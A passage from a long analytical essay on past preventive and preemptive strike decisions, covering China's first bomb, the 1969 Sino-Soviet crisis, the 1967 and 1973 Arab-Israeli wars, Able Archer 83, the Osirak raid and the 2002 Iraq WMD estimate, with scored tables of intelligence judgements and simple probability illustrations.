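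A peaceful outcome is also only weak evidence that not striking was the right decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would have done 20 units of harm, that a war started by a nuclear China would have done 1,000, and that the delay caused by the strike would have removed a quarter of the risk of such a war. Striking would then have made sense only if the risk was above 8%. At a risk of 10%, striking would have been the better choice, but there would still have been a 90% chance of peace without it.

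The better evidence is that Robert Johnson predicted China's caution and explained it. He reasoned that a small, vulnerable arsenal would give Beijing little to gain from aggression and a great deal to lose. The reasoning behind the decision not to strike looks right about Chinese conduct and at least partly wrong about the effects on other countries. Johnson's explanation would be much less reassuring about a technology that quickly made its owner stronger than everyone else.

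Fears that China would use its bomb recklessly continued after the test. In 1965 American naval intelligence predicted that China would be able to launch missiles from submarines within a few years, and navy officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

### Soviet threats in 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union was more worried about Chinese weapons than the United States was. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed on 15 March. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, argues that Mao Zedong meant the ambush as a limited warning against Soviet aggression, but Moscow took it as a sign that China was becoming more aggressive. The attack counts against the idea that a nuclear China behaved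 cautiously, though Gerson finds that China's arsenal had little apparent influence on the decision to attack.

Moscow responded by proposing border talks and threatening China at the same time. Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin described rockets with nuclear warheads and practically unlimited range. When journalists reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow denied that it was one. China ignored the first offers of talks, and a Chinese telephone operator refused to connect a call from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. In April China's premier, Zhou Enlai, called the Soviet actions "an empty show of strength".

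Over the summer the threats became more specific. Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush on the Xinjiang border. Soviet officials also asked foreign communist parties how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear programme. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, put the same question to a State Department official over lunch.

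American officials disagreed about what the question meant. Documents in Burr (2001), *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, show that the State Department treated it as a curiosity and thought an attack less likely than not. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". He also worried that the Soviets were using these conversations to make China believe that the United States approved. The French foreign minister told President Richard Nixon that the Soviets wanted to "scare China stiff" and get it to negotiate.

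On 27 August the CIA director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other communist governments. China ordered preparations for war that day and the next, and on 10 September it agreed to a meeting. Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport on 11 September. Formal border talks opened on 20 October, after China dropped its demand that Moscow first admit the old border treaties were unequal. CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched".

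Gerson thinks the soundings did the most to change Chinese minds, because a state would seem unlikely to discuss an attack with others unless it meant to carry one out. That inference is unreliable, since soundings show that a government is interested in an attack but not that it has decided on one. Washington approached Moscow three times in 1963 and 1964 about acting together against China's programme and then did nothing, and the Soviet Union later did the same over South Africa. Israel, however, approached Iran in 1977 about attacking Iraq's nuclear programme, according to Fuhrmann, and bombed the reactor four years later.

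The August ambush may have mattered as much as the soundings, since it surprised Mao and came two weeks before Helms spoke. The historian Lorenz Lüthi doubts that any of the three powers was following a plan in 1969 and describes a chaotic series of reactions. If he is right, the Soviet campaign was less deliberate than Gerson suggests, although uncoordinated threats can still frighten their target.

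### Whether Moscow was bluffing

Fuhrmann says that the Soviet Union "seriously contemplated" striking Chinese nuclear facilities. Gerson finds no evidence that it seriously considered a nuclear strike, but some evidence that it thought about a conventional one. The two accounts are compatible if Moscow was studying a conventional air raid while hinting at a nuclear strike.

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good, while Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, warned that this would mean world war. Shevchenko is an imperfect witness because, as Burr notes, he comes across as much less hawkish in his memoir than in an American record of a conversation with him in September 1969. American intelligence detected a stand-down of the Soviet air force in the Far East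 in late August. A stand-down can precede an attack, but it can also be meant to frighten an opponent. A later American estimate concluded that the hints were mainly meant to get China to negotiate.

The nuclear threat was therefore probably a bluff, though nobody can know what Moscow would have done if China had kept refusing to talk. The table gives scores for the main judgements on that basis.

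| Judgement in 1969 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow took the March ambush as a sign of wider aggression | Mao wanted no larger war | Probably a false positive about the danger |
| Zhou dismissed the spring threats as a show | Soviet troops attacked on the border but left the nuclear sites alone | Correct about a nuclear strike, too relaxed about the border |
| Beijing came to believe the threats and agreed to talk | No strike came | Probably a false positive about the threat |
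| Chinese leaders expected surprise attacks in September and October | None came | False positives about the danger |

If this is right, 1969 is a rare documented case of a threat that worked even though the threatener would probably not have carried it out. How well it worked depends on what Moscow was demanding. Gerson calls it a success because China agreed to negotiate, but *Standoffs* counts two Soviet threats against China that year as failures. The difference may come from which demand is considered, since China agreed to talks but the talks took decades to produce a final agreement.

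The threat also had effects that Moscow can't have wanted. Chinese leaders feared that Kosygin's plane would bring commandos on 11 September, then that an attack would come on the national holiday of 1 October, and finally that the plane carrying the Soviet negotiators would be armed with nuclear weapons. Each time no attack came, they took that as a sign that one was still coming. Mao left Beijing. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on alert without Mao's prior approval. It was their only known alert, and it included a type of missile that was not yet operational. If Soviet intelligence had mistaken the alert for preparations to launch, a bluff meant to produce talks could have led to a nuclear war.

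### What a small Chinese arsenal changed

An American attack in 1964 would have had to destroy a few plants, but by 1969 an attacker also had to destroy finished weapons. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a capable enemy might have destroyed on the ground. Even with good odds against each weapon, there was a serious risk that one would survive. As a hypothetical example, if an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten missiles, and those chances were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one.

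China's enormous army probably worried Moscow more than the risk of nuclear retaliation. Gerson reports that most Soviet military specialists did not fear a Chinese nuclear response, but feared that the army could cross the border, cut the Trans-Siberian Railway and tie the Soviet Union down in an endless war. Chinese leaders had little faith in their nuclear weapons either. Mao said in November 1968 that China was still, in a sense, a non-nuclear power. When Zhou met Kosygin, he warned that China would treat a strike on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end.

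The Soviet Union would also have had to attack without American support, and so start the war alone, as the United States would have had to do five years earlier. American officials chose neutrality, and Kissinger wanted to lean towards China. A 2010 Chinese magazine article claimed that Washington had threatened to hit more than 130 Soviet cities and bases if Moscow attacked, but Gerson found no support for this in the archives. State Department analysts also said that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and that China could rebuild whatever it lost.

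## Warnings of imminent attack in 1967, 1973 and 1983

In 1969 Chinese leaders expected a surprise attack and waited for it. Other governments expecting an attack have struck first, which is preemption in the strict sense. They have to judge what a rival will do within days rather than what a weapons programme will become in years, often from troop movements that would look much the same if the rival were merely frightened.

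### How rare preemptive wars are

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter calls a war preemptive if it breaks out mainly because the attacker expects to be attacked in the short term. The motive has to be fear and not greed, in a phrase that Sudetic (2014) quotes in *Pre-Emption and Israeli Decision-Making in 1967 and 1973*. Reiter found only three such wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in June 1967.

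Reiter attributes this rarity partly to political reasons, since a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose outside support. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, instead stresses that governments hesitate because they can rarely tell whether an opponent is mobilising to attack or out of fear.

Lindley's count in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) is much higher. He estimates that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive. But his data do not show how imminent a threat was, so he counts any war that a state content with the status quo started against one that wanted to change it. The two results are compatible. If Reiter is right that only three wars were preemptive, most of Lindley's 23 or so were preventive.

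Reiter's three cases are debatable. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study, points out that German leaders in 1914 also wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, which is a preventive motive. It considers 1967 arguably the only unambiguous case of pre-emption in a century. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) rejects even the 1967 case.

### June 1967

Early in 1967, Israeli military intelligence expected no war before 1970. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had an army fighting in Yemen, and Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, thought Nasser would stay out of Israel's border clashes with Syria.

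The 1967 crisis began on 13 May, when the Soviet Union gave Egypt a false warning that 10 to 12 Israeli brigades had massed on the Syrian border and would soon invade. Moscow had sent similar warnings several times in the previous year, but this one included numbers and dates, and Israeli leaders had just been threatening Syria in public. Nasser sent his chief of staff to Damascus to check. The chief of staff found no sign of a buildup, but by the time he reported back on 15 May, Egyptian troops were already moving into Sinai.

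Yariv knew about the Syrian reports but did not worry, because he also knew that Israel was not about to attack. Siman-Tov and Even (2018), in *The Six Day War*, think the central mistake was to assume, as Israeli analysts did, that Egypt and Syria saw Israel's forces as they really were.

Nasser then expelled the United Nations peacekeepers from Sinai, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and on 30 May signed a defence pact with Jordan. Israel had said publicly that it would treat closing the straits as a cause for war. Yariv had at first thought the deployment was defensive. On 19 May he told the general staff he could not say whether Egypt had meant to escalate from the start, and by 28 May he thought Nasser was willing to attack.

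Meir Amit, head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, gave a more exact forecast when he visited Washington at the start of June. An American record of his opinions, *Views of General Meir Amit, Head of the Israel Intelligence Service* (1967), became public only in March 2026. Amit estimated that Egypt had 82,000 troops in Sinai but did not expect a ground attack "for the moment". He thought a surprise air strike on Israel's airfields or its nuclear reactor at Dimona was "very possible" if Israel kept doing nothing, and said Israel knew the targets assigned to Egyptian air units. He also thought Nasser would rather provoke Israel into firing first.

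Israel found the warnings more alarming because of its nuclear site at Dimona. Nasser had said in 1966 that Egypt would go to war if Israel developed a nuclear bomb, and Egyptian aircraft had twice photographed the site. His threat of a preventive attack thus gave Israel another reason to strike first.

Israel had other reasons not to wait. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol believed that the first five minutes of a war would decide it, because whichever air force struck first could destroy the other on the ground. Most of the army were reservists, and the harvest went uncut while they waited in the desert. On 31 May Yariv's research department argued that each day of delay reduced Israel's chance of winning control of the air. Eshkol held the generals back for more than two weeks, hoping that Washington would end the crisis, until his government concluded that the United States would do little to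 help and would not object much to an attack.

On 4 June 1967 a majority of the Israeli cabinet voted to strike, partly to "prevent the imminent attack". The next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, and within a week Israel held Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

### Whether Egypt was about to attack

Betts considers Israel's 1967 strike the one clearly justified case of preemption, because the evidence of a coming attack was about as strong as such evidence gets and Israel could neither absorb an invasion nor stay mobilised for long.

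There is also considerable evidence that Israel did not face an imminent attack in 1967. RAND's researchers cite a historian who finds general agreement that Nasser neither wanted nor planned a war. American intelligence rejected Israeli warnings of an imminent attack in late May. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet days before the war, said in 1982 that Israel had had a choice in 1967. *Looking Back June 1967 Middle East War*, published in New Politics, uses his remark to argue that Israeli leaders did not really expect to be attacked. The magazine is openly critical of Israel, but Begin was hardly hostile to the country.

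The experts did not expect Israel to lose either. The CIA thought Israel could defend itself on every front simultaneously, according to the History News Network. Richard Helms, the agency's director, reported in a CIA memorandum to President Johnson (1967) that Amit had told him Israel would win in three to four weeks with about 4,000 military losses. Such losses would be heavy for a small country, and a reason to want to strike first, but they would fall far short of annihilation.

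Part of the disagreement is over the definition of preemption. Under Reiter's test, a sincere fear of attack is enough to make a war preemptive. Kurtulus requires conditions that outsiders can check: an acute crisis with both armies on high alert, offensive weapons that are vulnerable to attack, and rough equality in offensive strength. He argues that some of these were missing in 1967. He would also classify a war that starts from a mistaken fear as unintentional rather than preemptive.

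Israel probably acted from mixed motives. Its leaders took the threat of an Egyptian air strike seriously, but the argument that delay would worsen Israel's odds was preventive. It would have applied even if Nasser had planned to keep his army in Sinai all summer without attacking. Whether he would have attacked is unknown, because Israel struck first. Yariv said after the war that Egypt's original intentions were still unclear to him.

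### October 1973

Six years later Israel faced a real attack and did not recognise it until the night before. Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted back the land Egypt had lost. He offered peace in return for withdrawal, but Israel refused. He called 1971 "the year of decision", but it passed without a war. In 1972 he expelled about 15,000 Soviet advisers, which weakened Egypt's air defences and persuaded most observers that he had given up on war.

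Israeli intelligence rated war "improbable" or "highly improbable" from late 1970 until the eve of the 1973 attack. It saw many warning signs but had an innocent explanation for each. Egyptian troops were massing near the Suez Canal, but Egypt regularly held large exercises there. Syrian forces were moving up too, but Israel had recently shot down several Syrian aircraft, so Syria might have feared another strike. Analysts also believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so misjudging Egypt's intentions led them to misjudge Syria's.

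The innocent explanations became less plausible from 4 October 1973. The families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Cairo and Damascus, Soviet ships left Egyptian waters, and new aerial photographs showed the scale of the deployments. Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian source, warned that war was imminent. Around midnight on 5 October he sent word that it would begin the next day, before dark.

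Aides woke Prime Minister Golda Meir with the news at 3:50 a.m. At a meeting just after eight, the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for full mobilisation and an air strike on Syria's air force and anti-aircraft missiles. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan opposed both. "They'll say we are the aggressors," he said, according to minutes that Ynet reported. Meir sided with Elazar on mobilisation. She said of the strike that "the heart is tempted", but decided against it.

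Meir's main reason for not striking first was the expected American reaction. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, she assumed that Israel would need American arms and diplomatic support within days, and she followed advice from Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state. Washington had not expected a war either, so after an Israeli strike Egypt and Syria could have claimed that they were only responding, and Israel could not have proved otherwise. Mosaic's *Remembering and Understanding the Yom Kippur War* (2014) recounts that at 10:15 Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, though she told him that doing so would make things much easier. Egypt and Syria attacked early that afternoon.

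Meir could think this way because the 1967 war had moved the front lines far from Israel's cities, and her generals expected to recover quickly from a first blow. The war went much worse than they expected. By 12 October Israel had almost run out of ammunition, and Kissinger was calling its position "near disaster". The promised American supplies had not arrived, and Washington was still arguing over an airlift. The supplies did come, but nobody knows whether the United States would have refused them if Israel had fired first. In the first days of the war, Meir was tormented by doubt about the decision.

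Kipnis (2023) disputes the usual account of the 1973 war. He argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders, and that earlier political choices mattered more than the intelligence failure and explain why Israel did not mobilise sooner. On either account this was a false negative, but if Kipnis is right, Israel's leaders saw the danger and failed to act on it, so better intelligence would have helped much less.

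### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence, concluded from hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" (National Security Archive, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, 2015).

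*Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, in The Week, summarises the Soviet measures that the board listed. Soviet forces raised their readiness and moved nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions. They flew far more reconnaissance missions over NATO territory than in any comparable period. Air defence brigades in Warsaw Pact countries went on alert, and the Soviet Union suspended air traffic. Soviet forces lowered their readiness when the exercise ended.

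That timing is consistent with either genuine fear or ordinary precaution. At the time, the CIA dismissed the air defence alert as the standard response to an exercise. Moving nuclear weapons out of storage is harder to dismiss, though it is still evidence of preparation rather than of a decision to fire.

Sceptics say that this exercise could not have alarmed Moscow because NATO held such exercises routinely. The National Security Archive (2013) replied with records showing at least four elements that earlier exercises had lacked. The historian Simon Miles went further than most sceptics. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argued from Warsaw Pact archives that the Soviet programme for detecting a surprise attack was not yet operational and that Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. American intelligence agencies remained divided, but President Ronald Reagan came to suspect that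 Soviet leaders were "scared of us".

The alert measures strongly suggest that Moscow took the exercise seriously, but they are poor evidence that it came close to a first strike. A general's order to move warheads is little evidence of what the Politburo believed. Even so, the CIA's dismissal of the air defence alert resembles Yariv's mistake in May 1967. American analysts knew that NATO was not going to attack, so they found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared it would.

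| Judgement | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, May 1967: Israel is about to invade Syria | Israel had massed no troops | False positive about the danger |
| Israel, June 1967: Egypt is about to attack | Israel struck first | Contested |
| Israel, until the night of 5 October 1973: war is unlikely | Egypt and Syria attacked | False negative about the danger |
| Soviet Union, November 1983: NATO may be about to attack | NATO finished its exercise and Moscow did not strike | False positive about the danger, if the fear was real |

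Only one of these four judgements led to a first strike, and nobody can check whether that one was correct. Reiter's count covers wars, so it leaves out scares like the one in 1983. His finding of three preemptive wars in almost two centuries is therefore weak evidence of how often governments have wrongly believed that an attack was coming.

### How false alarms affect the next warning

By October 1973 Sadat had threatened Israel with war many times. Sudetic dates the collapse of his credibility to January 1972, after 1971, which Sadat had called the "year of decision", ended without war or a settlement.

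It was reasonable to discount Sadat's threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think a leader is equally likely to be serious or bluffing, and that a serious leader acts on any given threat half the time. After one empty threat, the chance that he is serious falls to 33%, after two to 20%, and after three to 11%. This reasoning holds as long as the leader's plans and means stay the same, but Sadat's changed. In 1971 the Soviet Union was still stalling on the weapons he wanted, and his reasons for fighting grew stronger as diplomacy failed.

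A scare in May 1973 added to Israel's complacency. Israel mobilised reserves and Egypt did not attack, which could mean either that the alarm had been false or that mobilising had deterred Egypt. Both interpretations were reassuring, because they suggested that the next alarm would probably also be false or that Israel could presumably deter Egypt again. Sudetic takes the second view and thinks the episode strengthened Israel's confidence in its military power.

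False alarms do not always lead governments to dismiss later warnings. Egypt had received several false Soviet warnings of an Israeli invasion before May 1967, yet it acted on the next one, which was also false. That warning was convincing because it gave precise details and because Israel had been threatening Syria, though Israeli leaders meant those threats as deterrence.

The 1967 strike also made it riskier for Israel to strike first in 1973. France stopped supplying Israel with weapons after the Six-Day War, which left Israel dependent on American arms. On the last morning before the 1973 war, Meir feared American displeasure most.

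## Iraq, 1981 to 2003, and Syria's reactor in 2007

In June 1981 Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin sent aircraft to destroy a nuclear reactor near Baghdad before it had started running. He risked turning American opinion against Israel, which Meir had been unwilling to do, even though this time no enemy was about to attack. Iraq then built a much larger nuclear programme in secret, which foreign intelligence services mostly missed. Although Iraq abandoned that programme in 1991, the United States invaded in 2003 largely to stop it.

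### The Osirak reactor

Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). It first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but agreed in 1975 to sell a 70-megawatt research reactor instead. The reactor became known as Osirak, after the French model, Osiris. Its core sat in a pool of ordinary water, a design that leaves few spare neutrons for turning uranium into plutonium.

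In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, gave Israel good reason to worry by publicly calling the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Fuhrmann records that Begin said shortly after the raid that Saddam would have built "three, four, five bombs" and brought about another Holocaust. Israel also argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later would have spread fallout over Baghdad. A physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982 disputed this.

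Israel had tried covert methods first. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse and damaged the two reactor cores waiting for shipment to Iraq. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. The sequence resembles the MAIM escalation ladder, which runs from covert sabotage up to air strikes, except that Israel did not announce any of it.

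Iraq therefore had warning signs but no ultimatum. Besides the sabotage, Israel had complained publicly about the programme since the late 1970s, and Iranian jets had bombed the site in September 1980. Washington knew more than Iraq did. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021) reports that in July 1980 the American ambassador in Israel, Sam Lewis, warned President Jimmy Carter after meeting Begin that Israel might strike. The raid still seems to have surprised Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan.

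On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in under two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died. Israel could bear the American displeasure that Meir had feared. Five days later Reagan approved a plan to condemn Israel harshly at the United Nations but limit its punishment, according to documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid* collection.

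### Whether the raid bought time

Defenders of the raid say it delayed an Iraqi bomb by years. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council staff member, argued that even a shorter delay was enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme for good.

How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends first on how fast Osirak could have made plutonium. Jeremy Tamsett, who has made the most careful case for the raid, assumed 25 kg a year. Other estimates were far lower. The table compares the estimates, assuming a bomb needs 5 kg. That is the minimum for an advanced design, which Iraq may not have been able to build.

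| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

Iraq would have needed two or three years to make enough plutonium for the three to five bombs Begin spoke of at the production rate Israel estimated, and 15 to 25 years at the rate the CIA estimated. The CIA thought Iraq could reach 10 kg a year by surrounding the reactor core with uranium, but would struggle to do so unnoticed.

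All these figures assume nobody intervened, which Reiter considers unrealistic. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, were due every two to four weeks. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi staff would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

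Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident in the inspections. Iraq had shut inspectors out for a few months in 1980, on the pretext that the Iranian raid had made the building unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Reiter's case is weaker where it relies on French firmness. France had developed a safer fuel enriched to about 7%, but Iraq refused it. In 1980 France shipped about 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93%, largely because the safer fuel was not yet on the market. Still, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) describes documents that suggest France had secret plans to keep Iraq from getting a bomb.

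### The secret programme after 1981

After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom the regime had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase.

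Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could go on confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to scatter and disguise their plants, and build outer walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest standing.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later.

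Reiter agrees that the raid strengthened Saddam's commitment, but doubts it slowed Iraq down. He thinks inspectors and French technicians had already made it impossible for Iraq to use the reactor Israel destroyed to produce plutonium for a bomb. He also thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 with or without the raid, because its scientists had not solved the problems of weapon design.

Accounts also differ on what weapons programme Iraq had before 1981. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but this comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several people with knowledge of the programme have accused of exaggeration or worse. Braut-Hegghammer described the effort before 1981 as "directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields 2025, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). If that description is right, Begin was correct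 about Saddam's ambitions but overestimated how far he had acted on them.

Some of the growth in Iraq's nuclear program after the raid would probably have happened anyway. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and the Iranian revolution had already increased Iraq's interest in a bomb.

On Delaney's second premise, Osirak shows that a state was willing to attack, but whether the raid caused the required six-month delay is disputed. Osirak is a poor precedent for the third premise, that the target will back down, because Iraq responded to the raid by spending far more on the work and hiding it.

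### What outsiders missed before 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American analysts had still not detected a coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. They thought Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s, according to the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate intelligence on Iraq.

Iraqi scientists were working to a shorter schedule. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and planned to build 1,000 more. Jafar expected these to be ready by 1993 or 1994, with enough enriched uranium for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995.

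After the war, American intelligence agencies learned that the programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". Iraq had encouraged this underestimate by pretending that the 1981 raid had ended its nuclear projects. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, as happened here.

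Inspectors found much of what intelligence had missed. In the summer of 1991 the IAEA confronted Iraq with evidence of uranium enrichment, and Iraq admitted to a large programme but concealed the extent of its centrifuge work. The rest came out in 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had organised the concealment, defected. Inspectors then obtained many hidden documents.

By then little was left to find. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. For four years Iraq had been hiding what remained of it, which looked to outsiders much as if the programme were still active.

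### The October 2002 estimate

Through the 1990s American analysts found no firm evidence that Iraq had resumed nuclear work. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but by 1997 they could not tell whether that period had already begun. Their uncertainty grew in 1998, when Saddam's obstruction ended inspections.

The turning point came in March 2001, when analysts learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but the Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought they were for rockets. They had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes for a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the army's specialists in conventional weapons wrongly advised that the tubes would make poor rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

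In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, completed *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The table compares the assessment's main judgements with the Iraq Survey Group's findings, as the WMD Commission reports them.

| Subject | Estimate of October 2002 | Finding after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
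| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had restarted its programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade | Iraq had not tried to restart it since 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges | Rockets were the best explanation |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents | It had no substantial stockpile |
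| Biological weapons | Iraq was producing them, partly in mobile plants | Searchers found no stockpile and no mobile plants |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the range that the United Nations allowed | This was correct |

The agencies had only moderate confidence in the nuclear judgement, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from it. The bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive weapons programme, and noted that Iraq had made unusually little effort to hide its purchases of the tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed, on weaker grounds, that Iraq had restarted the programme.

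The estimate also contained a reason not to invade. Analysts thought Iraq was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of strengthening Washington's case for war, but they expected it to attempt them if Saddam believed his regime was about to fall. They had low confidence in this forecast, but if they had been right about the weapons, an invasion might have provoked the attack Washington most wanted to prevent.

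The WMD Commission blamed poor collection and analysis. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological plants, for example, came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements. That differs from Montgomery-Amo's view that American nuclear estimates have tended to follow policy, though analysts can adopt the assumptions of those around them without pressure.

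### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

The surprise of 1991 strongly affected how analysts read later evidence, because in 2002 they worried about underestimating Iraq again. The commission found that they had turned a reasonable suspicion into a presumption that Iraq had the weapons, and in effect demanded proof that it did not. When Iraqi officials said, truthfully, that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story.

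Some of this caution was logical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think there is a 70% chance of a secret programme. If inspectors would find such a programme 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing cuts the chance to about 19%. If the country hides things so well that they would find it only 20% of the time, the same result cuts the chance only to about 65%. Iraq's past deceptions had made a clean inspection much less informative. The analysts' error was to go further and treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding, when a search that finds nothing may lower the chance of a programme only slightly but cannot raise it.

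Saddam made matters worse by being ambiguous about his weapons. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to keep Iran, Israel and his enemies at home unsure about them, according to *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013). Only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical stocks, so even a well-placed spy might have reported the wrong thing.

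For years this ambiguity had few consequences for Saddam. The political scientist Spaniel points out that Washington had answered Iraq's earlier violations with only occasional air strikes. But by February 2003, 100,000 American troops had gathered in Kuwait. The chief United Nations inspector, Hans Blix, later recalled that Iraqi officials became "almost frantic" in handing over material. On 17 March Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, and on 20 March the invasion began.

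Saddam partly misread the threat, hoping that France or Russia would prevent an invasion or that American casualties would turn the public against it. The United States carried out its threat in full and on schedule. Believing the threat sooner would have helped Saddam only if he could then have satisfied Washington, but Iraq had met the most important demand, to give up its weapons, years earlier, and the weapons it was supposed to surrender did not exist.

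This makes 2003 an awkward example of a threat being carried out. Iraq did violate limits on missile range and defied demands for inspections for years, but Washington mistook its compliance with the main demand for defiance. A target that expects such a mistake has less reason to comply with the next threat, however credible it is.

### A model of mistaken attacks

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that even a rational government can attack an innocent target. Their model has two states. One can invest in a weapon that would sharply increase its power, and the other can attack before the weapon is ready. The reasoning runs as follows:

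1. If the second state can see the investment, it can credibly threaten to attack, because it would rather fight now than face the finished weapon. The first state expects this and does not invest, so there is peace.
2. If the investment is hidden, the first state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon when it is too late to stop.
3. If the second state never attacked without proof, the first would give in to that temptation. If it always attacked, secret building would bring no benefit, so the first state would not build and the attacks would have no purpose.
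4. Neither state can therefore settle on a predictable policy. The first sometimes builds, the second sometimes attacks without conclusive evidence, and some of the attacks hit a state that was building nothing.

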